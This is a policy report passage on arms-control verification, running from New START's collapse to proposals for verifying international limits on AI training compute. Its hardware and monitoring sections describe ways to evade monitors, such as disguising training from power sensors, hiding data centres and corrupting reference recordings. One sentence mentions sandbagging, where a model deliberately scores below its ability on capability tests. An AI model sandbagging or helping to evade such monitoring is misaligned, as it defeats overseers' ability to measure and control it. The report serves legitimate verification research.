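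On 28 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally suspended its participation in New START and stopped sending data and notifications, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It stopped providing its own data the next day and most of its notifications on 1 June. The response was proportionate, but it left Russia knowing less about American forces and did nothing to restore inspections.

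In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. A single submarine returning from maintenance could have put it over the limit. The U.S. State Department concluded that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. The department had high confidence that there was no large-scale violation, and it did not judge that Russia's noncompliance threatened American security. It added that renewed inspections and data would have reduced, but not removed, the uncertainty about the exact number.

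This finding gives some support to the view that satellites and other national technical means are enough for adequate verification. Nearly five years after the last inspection, the United States could still rule out a large violation with confidence. But its judgment built on years of detailed declarations, which go out of date.

### What each side can no longer see

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Neither the United States nor Russia now has to declare its warheads, admit inspectors or report changes to its forces. The European Leadership Network points out that the treaty's legal ban on interfering with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring has also ended. Satellites still show silos, submarines and bombers, but each government is becoming less sure how many warheads the other's forces carry.

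Russia has lost as much as the United States. It can no longer check how many warheads the Americans put on each missile, or whether they have reopened the four launch tubes they disabled on each ballistic missile submarine to comply with the treaty.

Both countries hold warheads in reserve and could load them onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the possible increases as follows.

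| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, with much time and labour | About 400 more |
| Submarines | Realistically 400–500 more, over many months | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 available, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

At the maximum, which the federation considers highly unlikely, both deployed arsenals would nearly double. Experts differ on which country would gain more. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington began to add warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The European Leadership Network says that the United States could probably add more in total. Both may be right, since Russia could add warheads faster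 at first even if the United States could eventually add more.

Under New START, a large increase in deployed warheads would have shown up in the next declaration, and probably earlier in the notifications. Satellite images can still show a submarine in port, but not how many warheads each of its missiles carries. Either side could therefore add several hundred warheads before the other was sure.

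This matters less for immediate security than for each country's plans, because both keep submarines at sea that could retaliate after any attack. Officials who don't know how many warheads the other side has loaded are likely to assume a high number and load more of their own.

### The search for a successor

The two governments could extend New START only once, and they did so in 2021 for five years. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not take it up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new, "modernized" treaty. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control could no longer be a matter for Washington and Moscow alone, meaning that China had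 to take part. China refuses, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller.

On 11 February Russian officials said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The promise is unilateral, and neither side has inspectors who could confirm it is being kept.

In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and did not mention a treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin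 and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no specific reductions in the declaration. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the meeting could become a starting point but there was no basis for expecting formal talks soon, whether between two countries or three, the state outlets Sputnik and RIA Novosti reported. As of late November 2026, New START has no successor.

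Political disputes, as well as lack of trust in verification, stand in the way. Russia says it will not discuss nuclear arms separately from the rest of its relations with the United States, and China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists thinks mutual inspections are implausible for now and proposes "cooperative technical means", in which states would help each other's satellites count launchers and bombers. This could replace part of what New START provided, but satellites still could not count the warheads inside a missile.

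### Whether stricter verification makes agreements last

The 2026 Uppsala study by Wan and colleagues scored 31 agreements on six features and found that verification was stronger on average for high-risk weapons. It gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access, somewhat less to whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover, and the least to the inspectors' independence and provisions on national technical means. Even the high-risk agreements averaged less than 36.5 out of 100.

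The study's scores allow a rough comparison of how long well-verified and poorly verified agreements last, though the study did not test for a difference. The four highest scores went to START I, New START (56.8), the INF Treaty (53.7) and the 2015 agreement with Iran (48.8). START I ran its full term, Russia suspended its participation in New START, and the United States withdrew from the other two. The Antarctic Treaty (17.4) and a treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed (13.8) scored near the bottom, and both are still in force.

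Rivals demand strict verification when they distrust each other and have a lot at stake, and those are also the conditions in which agreements break down. Less is at stake in a ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, where few governments have badly wanted to put them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that inspection shortens the life of an agreement. It also doesn't show that strict verification can hold an agreement together after one side has decided that it would be better off leaving.

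### Late warning, weak response or changed aims

| Case | First clear warning | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1924–25 | Allies stayed in Cologne for a year, then withdrew the inspectors | Open rearmament about 10 years later |
| Krasnoyarsk | 1983 | Protests, then refusal to sign another treaty | Soviet admission after 6 years |
| North Korea | 1992 | Threats, then the 1994 freeze, then talks | Nuclear test after 14 years |
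| INF missile | 2013 or earlier | Protests, then withdrawal | End of the treaty after 6 years |
| New START | 2022 | United States withheld its own data | Expiry after about 4 years |

Late warning alone does not explain any of the failures. The INF case comes closest, because five years passed between the first reported Russian test and the American complaint, but the missile was still some years from deployment. North Korea's secret enrichment programme also went undetected for a time, but the plutonium available to North Korea after 2002 came from fuel rods that inspectors had watched for eight years.

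Weak response explains more, but the term covers two different situations. Britain and France had the evidence and, in 1936, probably the military strength to stop Germany, but they chose not to act. The United States had a much harder choice with North Korea, because using the available force could have started a war that killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. A government may fail to enforce an agreement because it lacks the will, or because enforcement would do more harm than the violation.

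Aims changed in nearly every case, including among the enforcers. Hitler's government wanted things its predecessors had not attempted. Britain wanted good relations with Germany after 1925 and lost interest in inspecting it. Gorbachev's government wanted better relations with the West and gave up the radar. The United States decided in 2002 it wanted missile defences more than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left the Iran agreement in 2018 although inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

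New START is a poor example of how states respond to violations, because nobody has shown a significant violation of its limits. Russia stopped the inspections because of the war in Ukraine, and the United States let the limits lapse partly because it wanted China included. Weisiger argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce one. By 2026, Russia and the United States were not open to one.

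These cases can't show how often inspection succeeds. They are famous largely because something went wrong, and agreements that both sides keep attract fewer historians. Even an unbiased sample of five would be weak evidence. If half of all agreements worked, five chosen at random would include at most one success about 19 per cent of the time.

The INF Treaty and the North Korean freeze are hard to count as either successes or failures. The treaty ended in a violation and a withdrawal, but it lasted 31 years and eliminated 2,692 missiles. The freeze failed to prevent a North Korean bomb, but it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years and left two large reactors unfinished.

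## The case for verifying limits on AI compute and training

No international agreement yet limits how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI model, so there is no treaty record to examine. The case that inspectors could verify such a limit has to rest on arithmetic, engineering designs and a few trials on small numbers of chips. As in nuclear arms control, the aim of verification is to give reassurance now and warning later.

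*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out one of the first detailed plans for verifying limits on AI training. Training a model on the scale of Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind announced in 2022, takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, linked by fast connections and running for weeks or months. Most organisations that can do this are large enough for a government to find and regulate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) adds that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical objects.

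### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, which engineers call GPUs or AI accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record every new chip before it left, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have controlled uranium at the mine. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could make such chips in secret today, because the plant would have to be too large and complex.

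Chips that factories have already sold are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips it has not traced to a company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for ten secret clusters of 100,000 chips.

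A large cluster also needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Ten thousand H100s, widely used chips from the American company Nvidia, draw about 10 megawatts (MW), and 100,000 draw about 100 MW.

### How much warning the running time gives

The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the number its chips do each second. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, but chips in a real run are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for each other, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable working figure. At that rate, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish a run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

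Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, so at the same 40 per cent efficiency it does 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If developers use less precise, eight-bit numbers, it can do roughly twice as many.

Suppose a visit at any point during a training run would reveal it. In the worst case, the run starts just after the inspectors leave and is not detected until their next visit. The longest interval between visits that still gives warning is therefore the length of the run minus the time other governments need to respond. The table uses response times of 7 days, which would probably require a penalty agreed in advance, and 30 days, the time it took to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran.

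| Chips used for 10^26 operations | Length of run | Longest interval, 7-day response | Longest interval, 30-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 22 days | None |
| 100,000 B200s | 13 days | 6 days | None |
| 100,000 B200s, eight-bit | 6 days | None | None |
| 10,000 H100s | 289 days | 282 days | 259 days |
| 10,000 B200s | 129 days | 122 days | 99 days |
| 10,000 B200s, eight-bit | 64 days | 57 days | 34 days |

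Monthly visits would be enough for sites with 10,000 chips, even in the fastest case. For sites with 100,000 B200s, weekly visits would be a day too slow even if the response took only 7 days, so inspectors would need instruments that monitor the site continuously. Sites that large are also the easiest to find. Smaller sites are easier to hide, but they take longer to finish a run, which gives inspectors more warning.

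Counting warning time only to the end of a training run is cautious, because developers usually refine and test a model before using it. But Shavit warns that people can copy a finished model undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer chips. Turning off the chips partway through training may not be enough, because the developer can save the half-trained model and finish it elsewhere. A response would therefore have to secure the model files as well as the machines.

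Shavit's design aims to detect a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. This might deter a developer who fears punishment, but it gives no warning. He suggests that a verifier who wants to intervene earlier can set the threshold for inspection at a fraction of the real limit. On 100,000 H100s, a run would pass a quarter of the 10^26 limit after about a week.

### Four things to verify

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and allows those above 10^25 only if the developer declares them and tests the finished model for dangerous abilities. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

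- where the chips are, including any that nobody has declared;
- that no undeclared large run is under way on the chips they know about;
- that a declared run keeps to its terms, such as its size, its training data or its methods;
- that a reported model test is authentic, meaning that the developer tested the model it really trained and reported the true result.

A developer could pass some of these checks and fail others. It might declare all its chips but use a tenth of them for a secret run, or train a model as agreed but submit a weaker model for testing.

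South Africa's enrichment plant left waste that nuclear inspectors could measure years later, but a finished computation leaves no such physical evidence. Inspectors verifying limits on AI training therefore have to monitor the chips while they are running, or rely on records that the developer could not have forged.

| Method | What it can show | Access needed | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
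| Chip counts and site visits | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Entry to data centres | Usable now |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, and the most computing they could do | None for satellites; electricity records for power | Usable now above about 10 MW |
| Network monitoring | What data enters and leaves a site | Devices on every cable, and a guarded building | Designs and early pilots |
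| Re-running samples | Whether recorded work happened as recorded | Stored records and a data centre both sides trust | Early pilot |
| Records made by the chip | What the chip was working on at random moments | New firmware, and possibly new chips | Some parts exist, but not secure against a state |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | A probe on each monitored chip | Trials on one chip |
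| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whatever staff know and will tell | Staff who can talk safely | Usable now, with unknown results |

### Finding and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes sending inspectors to declared data centres to count the chips and install cameras, so that chips could not leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their report, governments could begin such inspections almost immediately with current technology. Shavit would also have inspectors check the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips to confirm that the owner had not secretly sold them. An owner who did not want inspectors in the building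 could send the chips to a neutral site.

Inspectors have to compare the number of declared chips with the number that factories have shipped. Suppose factories have shipped a million H100s and inspectors find 950,000. The missing 50,000 are 5 per cent of the total, but they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. Some would be broken or misrecorded, and inspectors would have to work out how many.

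Satellites can search for undeclared sites, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller data centres are harder to identify, because one with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

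The researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. This is a single study, and no one was trying to hide the sites. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding even a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult but cannot be ruled out.

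How much such gaps matter depends on the limit. The next table shows how long a site of each size would need, again assuming H100s at 40 per cent efficiency.

| Limit (operations) | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

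A site too small for satellites to detect would need most of a year or longer to break a training limit of 10^26 operations on its own, but a site with 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10^24 in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest comes from a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty also sets a lower threshold, 10^22 operations according to Koopmanschap and Barten, above which an international authority would monitor training. Sixteen H100s could reach that threshold in about 18 days, and satellites would not detect them. A treaty with limits this low would have to rely almost entirely on tracking chips.

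Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. A state could spread one training run over several small data centres that each looked harmless, but a count of its chips would still include those at every site.

Electricity records can help find a large data centre because it uses power steadily day and night. Smelters, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified also use power this way. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a known site's electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much computing it did. Ten thousand H100s running for 290 days would use about 70 gigawatt-hours, enough for one training run of 10^26 operations. They would use a similar amount answering users' questions for the same period, so electricity records can rule out a large training run but cannot prove that one took place.

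### Network monitoring

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would calculate a short code, called a hash, from all the data passing through. Changing the data would change the hash, but nobody could work out the data from the hash. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data.

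Later the inspectors would choose some of the hashes, and the developer would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check it against the declared work. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

The device also has to stop either side from cheating through it. A developer could hide messages in the timing of its data or in the technical labels attached to it, so the device would replace both, using random numbers that both sides had helped to generate. An optical splitter would show the developer everything the inspectors received, so the developer could check that no secrets left with the hashes. The design contains no processor that both sides have to trust, which avoids the problem with information barriers for warheads.

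Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design is meant to stop the developer from sending the results of a secret training run out of the data centre, but it would not by itself prevent the run. It would also need guards, because somebody could carry the results out on a disk.

Another possibility is to restrict the connections between chips. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange large updates, but a finished model can answer questions with far less communication. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between them. The chips could still serve users but would be very inefficient for a large training run. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to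 anyone's code, but inspectors would have to check the cables in person.

### Re-running samples of a recorded computation

A developer can record a training run by saving the data, the settings and, at intervals, copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy at the start of each, and check whether they get the next copy. They repeat only a sample because repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original.

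This shows whether the recorded work is genuine. To show that nothing else took place, inspectors need what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which resembles the uranium balance in South Africa. Inspectors add up the hours all the chips were available, subtract the hours they have verified, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run.

A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a training run of 10^26 operations uses about 69 million. If the developer can account for 90 per cent of the site's hours, the remaining 7.2 million are far too few for such a run. But the same gap every month would add up to a full run in ten months, so inspectors have to keep a running total of the unaccounted hours.

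Re-running a calculation also has practical problems. The results can differ slightly each time, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to allow, and a cheat may try to hide within that margin. The developer will not want to give a rival its model and data, so the checks have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after July 2026, describes the pilot but gives no results. The firm has a commercial interest in the idea.

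### Records made by the chip

Under Shavit's plan, each chip would keep evidence of its own work. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into the chip would pause it, copy the part of the model in its memory, and store a hash of the copy where the owner could not alter it. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask the developer for the record of the training run that produced the copy. If the developer had no valid record, or the record showed a forbidden run, the inspector would have found a violation.

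Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly trains a model with 1.27 × 10^26 operations, spread over a year. Shavit assumes that the chips work at full speed, in which case the run would occupy about 4,000 of them, or 4 per cent. A chip has a 95 per cent chance of making at least one copy in 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.8 per cent chance of holding incriminating evidence. By the formula used earlier for repeated inspections, 60 chips would give a detection probability of

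1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90

That is five chips a month. The number rises to 771 a year for a run of about 10^25 operations, and to more than 24,000 a year for one the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Inspectors must check more chips as the limit falls, because a small run leaves evidence on fewer chips.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to detect a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. There are now about twice as many chips as he assumed, so if they were all three times as fast as an H100, the number of inspectors would double.

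These calculations depend on the chips keeping accurate records. A state can take apart the chips it owns, and Shavit accepts that with enough effort it could defeat their security. He expects such tampering to leave physical damage that an inspector could see. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, so the scheme could not cover them.

A chip could also help to prove its location by answering coded messages from several servers. Because no signal can travel faster than light, an answer that reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of its message being sent must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, however, and a state that extracted the key could let another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think that a separate secure processor, added to existing chips, might be designed and tested in less than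 two years.

### The 2026 trials with current sensors

The most detailed experimental evidence comes from sensors outside the chip, whose readings the developer's software cannot falsify. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of one H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained 17 AI models, used them to answer questions, or did other work. Their software identified the type of work correctly 97 per cent of the time, including for models it had not seen.

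Training an AI model produces a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use. The chip works out how to improve the model and then updates the model's parameters, and power use falls briefly during the update. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, and tested each on software that had learned from the other three. For three of the disguises, the software caught at least 99 per cent of the training samples. The disguise that was hardest to detect changed only a small part of the model and mixed that work with ordinary use. The software caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, or at least 98 per cent once Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looked for the brief fall in power.

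The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If they slowed a large run as much, 29 days of training would take 40 to 94 days. Even a disguise that worked would give inspectors more time to find the run by other means.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published on 24 November, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that GPUs drew during permitted work and had software flag anything different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. In the trial, the software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

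The monitor's accuracy depended on the reference recording. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. A developer could do much more harm by secretly running training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong.

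The false alarms would also be a problem at scale. One every 8.8 hours per chip would mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only when thousands of chips raised the alarm together, as would happen in a large training run. But nobody has shown this works, because both trials used a single chip and Kimpson's model was tiny. He also did not test his software against a developer that adjusted its disguise to fool it.

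Lucid Computing, a start-up, may provide a harder test. According to Amodo, the company has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

### Staff and model tests

People who work on a secret training run may report it. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Governments could offer AI staff similar rewards and protection.

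The more people know about a training run, the harder it is to keep secret. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 200 people will do so, but only an 18 per cent chance with 20. Such estimates can be far from the truth, as the Soviet biological programme showed by staying secret for years despite its huge staff. A state that controls its citizens closely can make silence much safer than speaking. Regular private interviews would let staff talk without having to seek out an inspector, though interviewers could not be sure of detecting a lie.

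Checking a model test mainly requires proof that the developer tested the right model. Some chips already have a protected area where only approved code can run. Both sides could approve the test, run it there and record a hash of the model. If the developer later used a model with a different hash, inspectors would know that the developer had changed or replaced the tested model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist a determined state. Even a secure test may be poor, because researchers still can't reliably measure many dangerous abilities. A model may also score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

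### How ready the methods are

Shavit's early proposal was a single system whose parts depend on one another. Wasil and colleagues took a broader approach the next year and sorted ten methods by the permission they require. States could use five of them on their own, including satellites, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require entry to data centres, chip factories or developers' offices, and two require chipmakers' cooperation. Wasil and colleagues note that some methods that depend on chip design have no track record in practice.

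In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A fully developed layer could verify compliance alone, and the others would catch what it missed. As with repeated inspections, the layers back each other up fully only if they fail independently, and they probably don't. For example, a hidden data centre would have neither taps nor sensors, so both layers would fail together.

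Baker and colleagues think that states could use the three layers that rely on people with little preparation. They expect that cheats could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of their methods need years of research, but they are more hopeful about what governments could do soon, because inspectors with enough access can do much of what technology cannot yet do.

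Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring equipment in data centres and at least one data centre that both sides had checked. The estimate is stricter partly because Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same chips for secret work, that developers can train models across many small sites, and that the computing needed for a given ability may fall quickly. The two reports therefore disagree more about how much access governments would allow than about the technology.

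None of these estimates is a measured result, and the 2026 trials have not yet tested a whole data centre. The trials do show that at least one part of the problem, telling training from other work on a single chip, is easier than it might have been.

Krawec's comparison with the IAEA is less encouraging. She looked at 24 of the agency's tools and rated three of them in detail for use with AI. She rated a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's consent. She rated voluntary reports by developers as medium, and a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, the equivalent of the inventories that nuclear plants give the IAEA, as low, because no international body has the power to demand one. But inspectors need such a list before they can count chips, choose a sample or work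 out how many chip-hours are missing.

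## The case against verified limits on AI, and the replies

Some critics would oppose limits on AI even if inspectors could find and count every chip. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI is the wrong kind of thing to limit, and that limits would hurt the United States more than China. Michaela Dodge is the arms control sceptic cited earlier, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

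### A general-purpose technology

Arms control often works by counting weapons and capping their number. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI this way. The same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design proteins, and an inspector would find no change in it from one task to the next. In their view, states really compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and inspectors cannot usefully limit any of these. They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

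The argument is strong against a ban on military AI, because inspectors would have to work out what each model was for. It is weaker against a limit on all large training runs, civilian or military. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan dealt with a similar difficulty by forbidding every national uranium mine, whatever its owner intended.

Computing time is also easier to count than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the compute accounting described earlier could work for the most advanced systems, though not for the many smaller ones.

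Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, but they admit that some chips get past the present controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Smuggled chips would undermine a treaty as well, but a treaty could at least put inspectors inside Chinese data centres, which export controls cannot do. Denial may also work only for a limited time, since Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western advantage in chips and chipmaking machines has a half-life of five to ten years.

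A more troubling difference from nuclear weapons is that inspectors might confirm the size of an AI training run without knowing how dangerous the finished model was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against agreed standards. Nobody has a comparable way to tell in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, conclude that AI researchers should help develop better verification, not that governments should give up on it.

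### An uneven bargain

Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to more or less obey an AI treaty because American law would enforce it. They think Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They believe China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. As evidence they cite China's record on trade agreements, along with German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. These cases make cheating plausible, but no AI treaty has been written yet, and they are not evidence that China has decided to break one.

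If one side is more open than the other, that is a reason to want inspectors. Suppose that journalists, courts and whistleblowers alone would expose 80 per cent of American violations and 20 per cent of Chinese ones. If inspectors in both countries caught half of the remaining violations, the figures would rise to 90 and 60 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 30. Inspection would add more in the closed state, provided that state didn't obstruct it more successfully.

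Dodge and Hochberg reply that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. American law also hasn't always kept the United States in its agreements. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty while Russia was complying.

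One objection to a limit on AI is that China is behind, and a limit would give it a chance to catch up. Inspection cannot resolve this, because even if both sides obeyed the limit perfectly, the weaker one could keep advancing until it reached the limit too. Whether the leader should accept that depends on how much its lead is worth.

### Daley's loop

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks monitoring AI training is promising but expects its politics to be self-reinforcing. His reference case is an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that exceeds a set amount of computation on covered chips, and to let the other side monitor it. Undeclared runs above the threshold would be illegal, but neither side would have to stop developing AI. The agreement would provide warning without a cap, which Daley considers a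 weaker bargain but still useful.

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run by both governments would compare narrow extracts from those records with chip inventories and other evidence. The secretariat could ask for managed access if something looked wrong. A real agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries that host the chips.

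If a state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, it restricts access. Reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work. The state also has to worry about what future software could extract from data its rival has stored. Restricting access leaves the rival with more doubt, which politicians and officials who dislike the agreement use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the state's fear of exposure. Better analysis can speed up this cycle, because software that finds violations can also find secrets.

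The loop becomes dangerous when each reaction is nearly as large as the one before. To use invented figures, suppose a host withdraws access that had added 10 percentage points to the chance of detecting a violation. The other side then demands more, the host withholds more, and so on. If each reaction is half the size of the last, the gap between what one side demands and the other allows grows as 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, but never exceeds 20 points. If each reaction is 90 per cent of the last, the gap approaches 100 points, and no agreement is likely to survive it.

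Daley's main proposal for slowing the loop is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before relying on the system, the two sides would test how much it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed comes close to filterability, because inspectors receive only hashes and the developer can see everything they receive. Researchers have also measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley doesn't think this shows that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state, and no filter can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

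Daley would also have the two sides test these doubts. Experts would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who paid for the work, repeat each other's tests and publish the range of uncertainty. Opponents would then find it harder to produce a new technical objection whenever agreement came near. The scientists who developed and tested methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban worked this way for two decades, but AI changes too fast to allow two decades of testing, so he wants short rounds that begin before any treaty.

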